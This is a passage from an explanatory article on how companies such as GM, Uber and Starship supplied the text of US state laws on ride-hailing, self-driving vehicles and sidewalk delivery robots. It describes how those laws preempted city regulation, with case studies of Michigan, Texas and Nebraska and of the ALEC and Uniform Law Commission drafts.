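# Company-drafted model bills and state preemption of cities: delivery robots, self-driving vehicles and frontier AI

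## How states, cities and outside drafters make law on new machines

Since 2016 American states have passed dozens of laws that let small delivery robots use sidewalks and self-driving vehicles use public roads. The companies that make the machines often supplied the text of these laws. Many of the laws also stop cities from writing their own rules. Lawyers call this preemption, which means that a higher government's law removes a lower government's power to regulate a subject. A related dispute now surrounds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them, but there Congress would preempt the states.

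### The two machines

Most statutes call a small delivery robot a personal delivery device. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* (2021) defines it as a ground-based device that carries cargo, can run automatically or under remote control, and falls outside the legal definition of a motor vehicle. Most sidewalk models are two to three and a half feet tall, weigh 50 to 200 pounds empty and move at walking pace, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Sharing Spaces with Robots*. They navigate with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a remote worker watching live video can take over when one gets stuck.

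A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle operated by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving without a person watching the road. Statutes also say "autonomous" or "automated" vehicle. Engineers build each system for an operational design domain, a stated set of streets, speeds and weather. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets safety standards for new vehicles and manages recalls, while states license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law and regulate insurance and liability. NHTSA's *AV Policy Section II* (2016) kept this existing division for automated vehicles. The division was easier to maintain when a person did the driving, because once software drives, a rule about how a car behaves in traffic comes close to being a rule about its design. Sidewalk robots raise less of this difficulty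 because they are not motor vehicles and the federal standards do not apply to them. Disputes over regulating them are therefore mostly between states and cities.

### What a city may decide for itself

The federal constitution does not mention cities and leaves them to the states. As the New Hampshire Municipal Association notes in *Dillon's Law versus Home Rule*, this has led to more than fifty different legal arrangements between American states and their local governments.

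The strict tradition takes its name from John Forrest Dillon, an Iowa judge who set it out in a railroad case in 1868. Under Dillon's rule a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grants necessarily imply, and those essential to its purposes as a city. Courts resolve any doubt against the city. The rule reflected a widespread belief that city governments were incompetent or dishonest, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Dillon's Rule* (2006), and it required local officials to get the state's permission for things as small as raising council salaries. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge of the same period, argued that towns had an inherent right to govern themselves. Courts in several states cited him, but Dillon's view won much wider acceptance.

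Dillon's rule was weakened by home rule, the power a state grants its cities to govern local matters without asking for permission each time. Ohio added home rule to its constitution in 1912. Its cities may adopt charters and run their own affairs as long as they do not conflict with state law, according to Cleveland State University's *Intergovernmental Relationships*. The National League of Cities' *Principles of Home Rule* credits a reform model that city officials published in 1953 with starting a wave of similar amendments.

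Home rule lets a city act before the state has legislated, but it seldom protects the city afterwards, because the city's rules must not conflict with state law. Some state constitutions, including California's and Colorado's, do protect a core of municipal affairs and leave courts to decide what belongs in it. *The Balancing Act* (2023) describes the usual position, which is that the state ultimately decides what its cities may do, whether Dillon's rule or home rule applies. Its publisher, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), is a group of state legislators and corporate members that publishes ready-made bills.

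A state statute can override a city ordinance even after the city's voters have upheld it, as happened in Austin, Texas. *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (Texas A&M Transportation Institute, 2017) explains that Texas lets any city of more than 5,000 people adopt a home-rule charter and write ordinances. Austin used that power to require fingerprint checks of drivers for Uber and Lyft, whose apps connect passengers with people driving private cars. The companies spent $8.6 million campaigning for a looser ordinance. In May 2016 the voters kept the council's version, and two days later both companies stopped service. The Texas Legislature's *TX HB100* (2017), which took effect on 29 May 2017, nullified every local ride-hailing rule in the state and contained no fingerprint requirement. Uber and Lyft then returned to Austin.

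### Floors and ceilings

HB 100 is an example of express preemption, in which the legislature states in the statute that lower governments may not regulate. Preemption can also be implied. In federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service, courts then infer Congress's intent from the statute's structure and purpose. They may conclude that the higher law covers a field so fully that it leaves no room for lower governments' rules, or that a lower government's rule obstructs the higher law's purpose. State courts apply these ideas, to varying degrees, to conflicts between a state and its cities.

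A city can also lose its power to regulate without a lawsuit or a state law that expressly bars city rules. *Uber Politics* (Rosebrook, 2019), a Michigan State University dissertation covering every state's ride-hailing law, found four states that gave authority over ride-hailing to a public utility commission. Their statutes lack the usual language against city rules, but cities there cannot regulate the companies or do not try.

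How much authority a city loses depends on whether state law sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that cities may add to but not go below. Illinois's ride-hailing law is a floor, forbidding local governments only from being less restrictive than the state. A ceiling bars cities from being stricter than the state. Duke University (2022) cites federal health privacy law as a floor that states can build on and federal cigarette law as a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions' *Fundamentals of Preemption* (2019) adds a third type, vacuum preemption, in which the higher government forbids local rules on a subject and enacts none itself.

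Most of the political dispute is about ceilings, which are state limits that cities may not exceed. The Local Solutions Support Center (2022), which campaigns for local control, accepts that preemption can be useful as a floor and cites state civil rights laws that let cities add to protections but not reduce them.

### Why legislators take text from outside

A state legislator may sit for a few months a year, or in Texas for 140 days every two years, with a handful of staff and several thousand bills to get through. Writing a bill on robots or tiers of car insurance takes knowledge that the legislator and staff do not have, and someone outside the office offers them a finished draft.

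Political scientists rank legislatures by "professionalism", an index of pay, session length and staff. Earlier studies found that less professional legislatures copy more ready-made text, and Rosebrook's data partly fit this. Less professional legislatures were substantially more likely to limit cities' power over short-term home rentals, though only nine states did so, which is a small sample. Almost every state passed ride-hailing laws within a few years, and she found no systematic pattern in which states moved first.

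*Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) shows more directly how this works, using emails between legislators and Uber's lobbyists in six states. The report comes from two labor advocacy groups that opposed the laws, and its tone reflects that, but the documents are specific. In Ohio a lobbyist sent each main sponsor draft testimony for the committees. In Florida the sponsor's staff emailed Uber the first version of the bill and called it "our Uber language". Lobbyists also supplied talking points and wrote messages for legislators to send to colleagues. One effect was that technical provisions could pass without discussion. The researchers could find no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Florida or Texas at which anyone raised whether drivers were employees.

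Uber's actions in Florida bordered on ordinary lobbying, in which a company asks legislators to change a bill they already have or to vote a certain way on it. A model bill is a text written for introduction in several states, and the label does not by itself show that a company wrote it. ALEC is the best-known publisher of model bills, but the Goldwater Institute, a conservative policy group, wrote one on home rentals that Arizona and Idaho adopted with slight changes, and the hotel industry's trade association wrote a rival one. The federal government also offered states a model policy for automated vehicles in 2016.

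A uniform act is a narrower category, drafted in open meetings by the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states. The best-known example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods across the country. An outsider can follow the drafting and see who argued for what. By contrast, Rosebrook found ALEC's draft ride-hailing act in the papers of a 2014 task force, but ALEC neither archived it among its model policies nor promoted it, and the agendas do not show whether anybody approved it.

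### The ride-hailing precedent

Uber and Lyft had taken ride-hailing through most statehouses before any state legislated on delivery robots. Colorado passed the first ride-hailing statute in June 2014. By Rosebrook's count, 26 states had one by the end of 2015, 40 by the end of 2016 and 49 by the end of 2018, with Oregon the exception. Thirty-eight of the 49 expressly barred cities from regulating the companies, and the four utility-commission states bring the total to 42. Racabi also counted 42 in 2018, in *State TNC and MC Legislation*. Smaller figures, such as the Texas A&M institute's 37 in May 2017 and Borkholder and colleagues' 41, reflect earlier dates or different definitions.

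Uber started operating in Baltimore in January 2013, and the taxi companies complained to Maryland's existing regulator, the Public Service Commission. In April 2014 an administrative law judge ruled that Uber was a common carrier, the legal class for businesses that transport the public, and gave it 60 days to apply for a permit. The commission agreed with the ruling. Uber sought a new statute instead of regulation under the old ones, and the legislature created a category separate from taxis and limousines. Most other states did something similar.

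The ride-hailing companies also got their bills before favorable committees. In the spring of 2015 they settled with the large insurers on whose policy pays at each stage of a trip. States regulate insurance, so the resulting bills went to insurance committees rather than the committees that deal with cities, and legislators spent their time on coverage limits although the same bills contained clauses on local power. Rosebrook calls this "functional fit" and tests it against Airbnb, the home-rental company. ALEC formally approved a model bill for home rentals, which it apparently never did for ride-hailing, but the bill had almost no success. Cities traditionally handle zoning, and most states left it to them. Two industries are a small basis for a theory, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that a model bill succeeds merely by existing.

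Starting service before seeking new rules also helped Uber. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes how Uber disregarded existing rules, gathered customers and drivers it could mobilize as lobbyists, and then won a separate set of rules on terms it could accept. Uber also had 370 registered lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, according to Borkholder and colleagues. But the approach could backfire. Mobility Lab reported that an Oregon bill that would have overridden Portland's rules collapsed after news broke that Uber had used software to identify city inspectors and deny them rides.

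The ALEC draft and partisan conflict explain less about these laws than is commonly claimed. Very few states copied the draft word for word, and it had no clause barring city rules, so that part came from somewhere else. ALEC circulated its text in October 2014, four months after Colorado had enacted a very similar one. Either text may derive from the other, or both from something earlier. In Rosebrook's models, neither party control nor a rule in the state's largest city predicted when a state acted, which gives no support to the idea that Republican legislatures were punishing Democratic cities. States with more union members acted later.

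### One rule or many

One argument for a single state rule is that vehicles cross city lines. Without one, a driver who takes a passenger from San Antonio to Austin, or a company opening in its tenth city, has to comply with a different ordinance in each place. The problem is worse for a self-driving car in a metropolitan area with thirty municipalities, because its software has to apply every ordinance correctly without a driver's help. Small cities may also lack the staff to regulate these vehicles. AAMVA, which favors local involvement, concedes that local agencies may not have the resources to monitor and enforce a permit system. City rules also sometimes serve private interests. The Mississippi Center for Public Policy, which supports the state laws, argues that taxi interests used local government to keep out a competitor, and that Uber and Lyft went to the states in response.

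One argument for local rules is that cities know their own sidewalks. A wheelchair user needs a clear path at least three feet wide, and whether a stopped robot leaves that much room depends on the particular sidewalk, its trees and signposts, and how many people are walking there. Cities also deal with the consequences when something goes wrong, and a state law can remove the fees that would have paid for enforcement, as HB 100 did. Local rules may not stop a useful service, either. In 2017 ride-hailing companies were complying with them in dozens of Texas cities, and the Texas A&M institute found no clear evidence that such rules had significantly slowed the industry's growth nationally.

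Light (2016), in *Precautionary Federalism and the Sharing Economy*, proposes that while a new service's effects are unknown, the default should be several regulators and no sweeping preemption. She allows exceptions where uniformity is worth more, and expects that authority may move to a single regulator as evidence comes in. One of her reasons is that a company seeking a single rule has an incentive to share data or change its practices to get it. A state that grants that rule in the first year loses this leverage.

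The strength of the two cases depends on the kind of rule. The argument that machines cross city lines is good for rules on brakes, lights, insurance and the definition of the machine, which apply wherever it goes. It is much weaker for limits on how many robots may use a given block, and weaker for robots that never leave a neighborhood than for cars that cross a county. AAMVA's 2021 advice to the states divided the rules similarly. It recommended common definitions and equipment requirements, and suggested that states consider letting each local government decide whether to admit the robots, where they could go, how many there could be and which companies could run them.

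## Who drafted the self-driving vehicle bills

By 2021 most states had acted on self-driving vehicles, by statute or executive order, and several had taken their text from outside the legislature. In February 2017 only eight states had self-driving car laws, but legislators in 20 had filed bills that year, according to a Volvo count reported by the Associated Press in *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (Lowy, 2017). Federal regulators had issued guidance but no binding rules. Legislators could get a draft bill from General Motors, its rivals or a law professor, and later from ALEC or the Uniform Law Commission. The drafts, some of which spread to many states and others to none, differed on who may run a driverless fleet, what a company must promise the state beforehand, and whether cities keep any authority over the vehicles.

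### General Motors and the SAVE Act

Michigan's governor signed four self-driving vehicle bills on 9 December 2016. Kirk Steudle, who ran the state's transportation department, told Fortune that GM and other automakers developed the legislation and presented it to his department and to Senator Mike Kowall, who introduced it. Korosec (2016), in *Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country*, reports that the bills allowed companies to test cars without steering wheels or pedals and to sell driverless cars to the public after testing and certification.

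The dispute was over SB 996, the SAVE ("Safe Automated Vehicle") Act, which allowed on-demand fleets of self-driving taxis but let only "motor vehicle manufacturers" run them. On its face, this excluded Uber and Google, whose self-driving project was about to become a separate company called Waymo, because neither company made cars for sale.

After Google and Uber complained, the legislature put an exception in a companion bill, SB 995. According to *The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017), a company from outside the car industry qualifies if it has manufactured automated vehicles in the United States that it certifies to federal safety standards, has driven them at least 1 million miles on public roads with a test driver aboard and the system engaged, and holds at least $10 million of insurance. The mileage test strongly favored Google, which had been driving on public roads for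 years, over newcomers. Steudle said both Google and Uber were now comfortable that they could qualify. On the day of the signing, Uber's spokeswoman said the company still opposed SB 996 and did not think other states should use the bills as a model.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specializes in automated driving, told Fortune that the exception was so unclear he could not say what it did. He had already criticized the package's treatment of the word "operator", which could cover the taxi company, the engineer who starts the car, a passenger and the driving system itself. This mattered because Michigan's vehicle code attaches many duties to the operator.

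GM then took the bill to other states. By February 2017 legislators had introduced versions without Michigan's exception in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee, and Lange and colleagues found a sixth in Oregon with a somewhat broader definition of manufacturer. The Massachusetts and Tennessee bills went further than Michigan's by requiring that a company had "distributed" vehicles. If a court read that word to mean distribution through dealers, few companies other than the established carmakers would qualify. Lange and colleagues, antitrust lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, also pointed to crash-notification requirements that seemed to fit GM's OnStar service, and to clauses that shielded carmakers, but not software developers, from liability when somebody else modified a car.

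Their article argues against the bill. Smith (2017) was milder about the Georgia version in *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots*, calling it a thoughtful attempt to fit automated driving into the state's existing law. The Georgia bill gave manufacturers' fleets a special legal framework, and he thought it was unclear whether other developers could still operate outside it. He found Maryland's bill clearly restrictive.

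The evidence of GM's role outside Michigan comes mainly from legislators. Lawmakers in four states told the Associated Press that GM lobbyists had asked them to sponsor the bills. One of them, Representative Mike Zalewski of Illinois, said he filed his bill after GM sought him out. Senator William Ferguson of Maryland said he filed at GM's urging, partly in the hope that the company would expand a transmission plant near Baltimore, and later clarified that GM had not explicitly promised to do so. Harry Lightsey, a senior GM lobbyist, denied the lawmakers' claim, saying, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging." His denial is hard to believe because the lawmakers' accounts agree and they had no obvious reason to invent the requests.

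The campaign contributions are weaker evidence. GM had given $2,000 to Zalewski, $2,500 to his Republican co-sponsor and $3,500 to the bill's sponsor in the Illinois Senate. In Tennessee, it had given $3,000 to the Senate sponsor's political committee, and $2,000 to the House sponsor a month before he introduced the bill. Both Zalewski and the Tennessee House sponsor denied any connection. Large companies routinely give state legislators sums of this size, which are small compared with the value of a monopoly.

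GM's public argument was about safety. Lightsey said that public acceptance would be critical and that one unsafe product on the roads could do lasting harm to the whole technology. The worry was reasonable, but the clause was a poor answer to it, because a company's experience building cars is little evidence of how good its driving software is. Lange and colleagues noted that, in the reports California required for 2016, technology companies had driven hundreds of thousands more automated miles than the carmakers, and their test drivers had taken over less often. GM had itself entered the field earlier that year by agreeing to acquire Cruise, a start-up that the clause would have shut out had it stayed independent.

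GM's rivals Ford, Volvo, Uber, Lyft and Google had founded the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets in April 2016, according to the Austin Monitor (2016). The coalition told the Associated Press that the bills would favor one company and keep technology firms from testing or deploying self-driving vehicles. Audi and its parent Volkswagen had a different complaint, that the bills could exclude cars like theirs in which a person must be ready to take over.

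In Arizona, the governor's staff and several legislators met GM, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and others to discuss GM's proposal. Senator Bob Worsley, a Republican who called the proposal protectionist, said everyone except GM opposed it. Representative Faith Winter, a Colorado Democrat, declined to file it, saying, "We didn't want to pick winners and losers." By April 2017, only Michigan had enacted a version.

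### Texas SB 2205 and the industry's bill

In Texas, the companies at first wanted no law. Senator Rodney Ellis, a Houston Democrat, proposed in 2015 that the state police set minimum safety requirements for self-driving cars and that companies notify them before using public roads. A Google representative registered against the bill at the hearing but declined to say why. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, representing twelve carmakers including GM and Ford, said that legislating early could accidentally limit the technology. The Texas Tribune's *Self-Driving Car Bill Stalled by Google, Carmakers* (2015) reported that the committee adjourned without a vote. Ellis predicted that the industry would return to ask for "clear instructions on what we can and cannot do".

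In March 2017, Representative Charlie Geren, a Fort Worth Republican, filed a self-driving bill that would have required a $10 million bond or insurance policy and a device that recorded data about a crash. GM's Lightsey praised him for filing it and said the landscape was changing so fast that some framework would aid testing. Waymo called the bill unnecessary. Geren described it as a placeholder and told The Texas Tribune, "I'm trying to get everybody in the business together on one bill" (*GOP lawmaker wants Texas law to catch up to driverless cars*, 2017).

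Senator Kelly Hancock filed the bill that eventually passed, SB 2205, on 10 March. The first version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017), dealt mainly with research and testing. It required owners to tell three state agencies when and where tests would happen, carry $10 million of insurance and put a sign on the back of the car marking it as a test vehicle. Carrying passengers required data on the system's safety, and running without a human operator required a certification to NHTSA. The bill also barred cities from imposing any fee, registration, franchise or regulation on the vehicles.

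On 24 April the Senate transportation committee approved a substitute, also printed as *S.B. No. 2205* (2017), by nine votes to none. It dropped the notices, the sign and the $10 million, and allowed a car to drive itself on any Texas highway with nobody inside if the car could obey traffic law, met federal standards, had a recording device, carried normal registration and had the same liability cover as any other car. The owner of the driving system counted as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. The ban on city rules was the only one of the filed bill's main restrictions to survive, and the committee extended it to state agencies.

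The substitute also met the objections that rivals had raised to GM's bill elsewhere. It did not require operators to be carmakers. It still protected carmakers from liability for other people's modifications, but now protected makers of driving systems too. Its ban on local regulation also covered cars that ask a human driver to take over, the type Audi was planning.

Texas records whether witnesses are for a bill, against it or "on" it, meaning they give information without taking a side. The committees' lists, both titled *Witness List SB 2205* (2017), show that positions changed in just over three weeks.

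| Organization | Senate committee, 19 April | House committee, 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | For | For |
| Waymo | On | For |
| Toyota | On | For |
| Ford | For | Not listed |
| Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers | For | Not listed |
| Self-Driving Coalition | On | Not listed |
| TechNet (technology trade group) | Not listed | For |
| City of Arlington | For | Not listed |
| Texas Trial Lawyers Association | Against | On |
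| Texas Watch (consumer group) | Against | Not listed |

By May the House list had nobody against the bill. The trial lawyers probably moved to neutral because the liability shield had been removed. The committee's substitute contained the shield, but *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017), the House Research Organization's May analysis of the bill, does not mention one. Texas cities were almost absent. Arlington, which had hosted rides in a driverless shuttle, registered in favor of the bill even though it would stop the city from regulating such vehicles, and no city appears on the House list.

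The House analysis records no argument for or against the ban on city rules. Supporters of the bill said that companies needed certainty, and that a driverless car could do no more damage than a human driver and so needed no extra insurance. Some opponents wanted no law, so that the market could regulate itself. Others wanted higher insurance requirements, since a small firm that retrofitted cars might be unable to pay for its mistakes. The Houston Chronicle's *Texas Senate Unanimously Approves Bill to Create Self Driving Vehicle Standards* (2017) described the ban as the latest of several measures that session to curb local regulation. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 on 27 April, and it took effect on 1 September.

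No public document names a company as the author of SB 2205. Hancock credited a work group of Senate and House leaders, and the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 2205* attributes the demand for the bill to unnamed "interested parties". The record does show that the industry's objections disappeared as the text changed in its favor. Hancock also had his own reasons for wanting light regulation. He told Texas Public Radio that other states had driven innovation out by regulating it. The station pointed out that California had stricter rules and more companies testing, and that Uber, which had moved its program to Arizona after a clash with California's regulators, returned to California within three months.

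### How far the industry's text traveled

There is firmer evidence of where the wording came from in Nebraska. In 2018, Senator Anna Wishart proposed a pilot project that would let Lincoln run a driverless shuttle downtown. The Nebraska Legislature reported that Uber's representative opposed it at the hearing, arguing that it would favor whichever company became the city's partner. Uber and its allies had used a similar argument against GM. When the bill reached the floor, Senator Tyson Larson, with Wishart's approval, replaced the pilot with a statewide authorization of driverless cars that barred cities from making their own rules.

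Flatwater Free Press' *Self-driving cars, collecting data in Omaha, could be rolling closer to Nebraska* found that Larson's amendment closely matched a model bill the Self-Driving Coalition had drafted. Larson said he did not recall where his language came from. Tesla, which was not a founder of the coalition, paid a Lincoln lobbying firm more than $63,000 that year to support the amended bill and one other. Curt Friesen, a Republican who chaired the transportation committee, complained that the bill had been "hijacked". He tried to require companies to report when their systems disengage, but the bill passed without that requirement.

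Shared phrases suggest that a common text reached other states too. A draft put before a committee of the Oregon Legislature in 2017 uses the term "on-demand autonomous vehicle network", meaning a fleet of driverless taxis that passengers summon with an app, much as ride-hailing statutes describe Uber and Lyft. The term also appears in a 2019 Utah bill, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature still used it in 2026 with a nearly identical definition. The Texas committee's text doesn't use the phrase, so Texas and Nebraska seem to share a structure more than wording. Both texts allow driving with nobody aboard, set a short list of conditions that ordinary cars already meet, and bar city rules.

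Identical definitions of an automated driving system are poor evidence that one self-driving vehicle bill was copied from another, because most drafters took their definitions from J3016. In that document, the engineering society SAE International sets out levels of driving automation up to level 5, for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

The number of states with a self-driving vehicle law depends on what counts as a law. A University of Alabama report, ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021), put it at 38 plus the District of Columbia, including executive orders and laws that cover only testing. In RealClearPolicy's *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, successor to the Self-Driving Coalition, counted only states with statutes allowing deployment and found 25, with 56% of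 the population. Alabama, Kentucky and South Dakota in 2024 passed laws that allow fully autonomous vehicles, according to Route Fifty's *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024).

Besides permission to operate, the association supports law enforcement interaction plans. A company files its plan before it operates, explaining to police how to reach its support staff, move a car off the road and tell whether the car is driving itself. The association wrote in RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024) that state statutes now require these plans. The Texas act of 2017 did not require them. The association wants a single federal standard for design, construction and performance. TechNet addresses cities more directly, recommending in *Autonomous Vehicles* that states not make local permission a condition of testing or deployment,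 because a patchwork of local rules would hinder travel between jurisdictions.

### ALEC's resolution and act

ALEC took up self-driving vehicles before the coalition did. Its board approved a resolution on them in January 2014 and an amended version in September 2018. ALEC's *Resolution on Automated Driving System Legislation and Regulation* is a statement of opinion for a legislature to adopt and contains no rules. It opposes laws that would restrict innovation in automated driving. The 2013 draft defined autonomous vehicles in ALEC's own words, while the amended version uses the vocabulary of J3016 and recommends that legislators do the same. The amended version also states that cities and counties should leave registration, licensing, insurance and operation to the state.

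In Texas in 2015, the industry itself wanted a resolution against regulating. Once the companies came to favor permissive statutes, ALEC had a bill to offer too, the *Driving Automation System Uniformity Act* (2018). Its one operative section reserves to the state the power to regulate vehicles equipped with driving automation and cancels any city or county rule on the subject. The act applies to automation levels 1 to 5, including ordinary cars with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. It does not authorize driverless cars, define their operator or address insurance.

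As worded, the ban covers only rules that single out vehicles *on the basis of* their automation, so a city could presumably still set a speed limit for every car on a street. According to the summary, the act is meant to "preserve the traditional state and local authorities". That is an odd description of a text whose only effect is to take power from local governments, though it fits the idea that cities never regulated vehicle technology in the first place.

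ALEC published the act a year after Texas had enacted a broader ban. MultiState counted eight states that already overrode cities in early 2019, not including Utah, which had only a proposal. ALEC was therefore following state laws more than shaping them. One state, Oklahoma, did adopt the act almost word for word in 2019.

### Drafts from public bodies and a law professor

The federal government gave states recommendations, which someone in each state would still have to turn into bill text. NHTSA worked with AAMVA on the Model State Policy of 2016, and NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017) based its later advice to state officials on that partnership. The vocabulary of both documents spread easily. Hancock said that SB 2205's definition of an automated driving system mirrored NHTSA's, and TechNet tells states to follow the 2017 guidance.

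Nebraska's motor vehicle department asked a senator to introduce LB 142 in 2019. The bill dealt with liability in crashes, drew on federal guidance and required at least $5 million of liability insurance. Leighton Yates of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers opposed it because the 2018 law already dealt with liability, Roads & Bridges reported. Yates had registered in favor of SB 2205 in Texas two years earlier. According to Plural's *LB 142* (2019), Nebraska's legislature postponed the bill indefinitely in August 2020.

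Smith's own complete statute, *Model State Automated Driving Law* (2017), required much more of companies than the industry's text did. A state could register an automated vehicle only if a company, the "automated driving provider", vouched for it. The provider had to warrant to the public that the vehicle's automated operation was reasonably safe, and tell regulators that clear and convincing evidence supported its belief in that safety. It also had to carry insurance that paid injured people regardless of fault. If the provider sold the car, it had to post at least $10,000 to cover the owner's loss in case the state revoked the registration. A database shared between states would record all this.

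The Uniform Law Commission made Smith the reporter for its own draft, which meant he prepared the text for the drafting committee. His main idea survived in the commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), which covers deployment but not testing.

1. A company declares to the state that it will be the legal driver of certain vehicles. It must have helped substantially to develop a driving system, have sent NHTSA a safety self-assessment, or be a registered maker of vehicles or vehicle equipment. It swears, under penalty of perjury, that sufficient evidence shows the system can obey the rules of the road.
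2. The company designates the particular vehicles for which it accepts that role.
3. The owner, who may be somebody else, registers the vehicle. The state may not register an automated vehicle that no company has designated.

When a designated car speeds, the company gets the ticket. The state agency can investigate the company at the company's expense and can refuse or withdraw recognition at any time.

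The committee dropped much of Smith's draft, including the no-fault insurance, the owner's guarantee, the database and the public warranty, and changed "clear and convincing evidence" to "sufficient evidence". Its version still gave a state agency far more control than Texas's SB 2205 did, since that act barred state agencies as well as cities from adding rules. Its eligibility rules were much more open than the SAVE Act's, since a software developer qualified by having developed the software.

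The uniform act has no section on cities. It leaves the state's vehicle code in force, including any power that code gives local governments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market policy group, welcomed most of the act but advised states not to adopt it until the commission fixed two problems. CEI's *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* argued that the three qualifications would shut out rental companies, which buy their cars and do not develop them. It also objected that the act did not stop cities from discriminating against automated vehicles, although it supposed that the commission had avoided the question because it was contentious.

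The objection about rental companies is weaker than it looks, because the commission says in its comments that the owner and the legal driver may be different companies. It gives the example of an automaker that stays responsible for cars it has sold to individual buyers. A rental firm could presumably buy cars on the same terms, but it could not become the legal driver itself and would depend on the manufacturer to remain in that role. The objection about cities is accurate and concerns the clearest difference between the uniform act and the texts from the industry and ALEC.

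No state appears to have adopted the uniform act. The Uniform Law Commission's catalog lists 42 states that enacted its 2000 act on athletes' agents and none that enacted its act on automated vehicles. In 2020, Washington considered a bill, HB 2470, that used the act's terms. Reviewers on the Washington State Autonomous Vehicle Work Group asked why the state needed a new expression such as "dedicated automated vehicle" when the automation levels were widely accepted. They also noticed that the bill required the licensing department to register automated vehicles but gave it no criteria for doing so. The commission had left such details flexible out of respect for state agencies, but the people who would run the system saw the flexibility as a gap.

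### Did agreement among the firms decide it?

What happened to these drafts suggests that agreement among rival companies mattered more than who wrote the text. Texas is the best test because the state stayed the same while the companies' positions changed. In 2015 Google and the carmakers both opposed a bill, and it died without a vote. In 2017 GM, Ford, Toyota and Waymo ended up supporting a bill or raising no objection, and the Senate passed it unanimously. GM had worked hard for the SAVE Act in several states that winter, but in Arizona every other company at the meeting opposed it, and Winter declined to file it in Colorado to avoid favoring some companies over others.

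The failed copies are weaker evidence than they seem, because most bills on this subject fail. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in* (2025) reports that legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles in 2025, and that four states and the District of Columbia had enacted any by August. Six bills could easily have failed to pass by April 2017 even if nobody had opposed them. Arizona and Colorado are better evidence, since a legislator in each state objected that the bill favored some companies over others, but only the Arizona account mentions opposition from rival companies.

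Michigan is a partial exception because it enacted the SAVE Act while Uber was still objecting to it. But GM was lobbying in its home state, other automakers had helped to develop the package, and the legislature needed a special exception to quiet the technology companies. Ford, which belonged to the coalition that fought copies of the act, thanked Michigan at the signing for the companion bill.

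It is harder to separate the effect of the companies' agreement from the effect of the bill's content. The firms united behind SB 2205 after the committee had removed nearly everything that would have cost them money or delayed them. Hancock and his colleagues may have passed it because they liked a light law, with or without the companies' consent. The same uncertainty applies to Nebraska's LB 142, a public agency's bill that would have raised insurance requirements. Carmakers opposed it and it died, but some legislators may have preferred the lighter law they had passed the year before.

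Two of the other drafts limit the claim further. The uniform act failed even though there is no record of an organized company campaign against it, so a lack of company opposition was not enough to get a bill passed. Nobody with a large lobbying staff had a reason to promote the act in state after state, and by 2019 many legislatures had already acted. Oklahoma shows that a trade group's agreed text was not necessary either, at least for a bill with a single point. Automakers and software developers had little reason to fight each other over whether cities should regulate their cars.

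The agreement of some groups outside the industry mattered more than that of others. The trial lawyers dropped their opposition to SB 2205, apparently after getting the liability shield removed. Cities had more to lose but hardly took part. Meanwhile, the companies overcame their earlier division. When Jeff Farrah testified to Congress for the industry association (Farrah 2023), its members included Waymo, Uber, Ford, Volkswagen and GM's subsidiary Cruise.

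## How Starship's text became the first delivery robot laws

Starship Technologies faced almost no competition from other companies over the delivery robot bills of 2017, while rival companies fought over that year's self-driving car bills. Ahti Heinla and Janus Friis, two of Skype's founders, started the firm in 2014 to build six-wheeled robots that carry groceries and takeout along sidewalks. By April 2019, eight states had legalized such robots. There is good evidence that Starship helped shape the laws in Virginia, Idaho, Wisconsin and Washington, but very little evidence about its role in Florida, Ohio, Utah and Arizona.

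### A robot that might be a motor vehicle

In January 2017, Starship's lobbyist, David Catania, told the Associated Press that existing law had gray areas about whether the robots were motor vehicles. Starship sought legislation, he said, because it "wanted to make sure there's no doubt about its legality", according to the AP report in Claims Journal. Two years later, he told Washington state legislators that the law could bar the robots from sidewalks if they met the state's definition of a motor vehicle, according to HeraldNet's *Embracing the future might entail regulating the robots*.

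Virginia's vehicle code suggests that the worry was genuine. The code defined a vehicle as nearly any device that could carry people or property on a highway, and a motor vehicle as one that propelled itself. A highway included the entire width of a public way, and the code described a sidewalk as part of the street. A motorized cooler carrying groceries on a sidewalk fit these definitions. The code already made exceptions for bicycles and self-propelled wheelchairs, but not for a cart that drove itself.

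In *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017), the Virginia General Assembly responded with another exception. It took delivery robots out of the definition of "vehicle", exempted them from the rules for freight carriers, and gave them the rights and duties of pedestrians on sidewalks and crosswalks. Wisconsin's bill also had to exempt them from registration.

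Despite the gray area, Starship was running a pilot in Redwood City, California, without any state law. In Idaho, the city of Coeur d'Alene had authorized robots on public property in 2014, but nobody had used them for deliveries. Nick Smoot, who ran a local technology group, said companies were waiting for a state law (Blitz, 2017, *Robot delivery gets green light*). His explanation looks weaker in hindsight, because no company had used Idaho's law two years after it passed, according to NW News Network.

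### Finding sponsors

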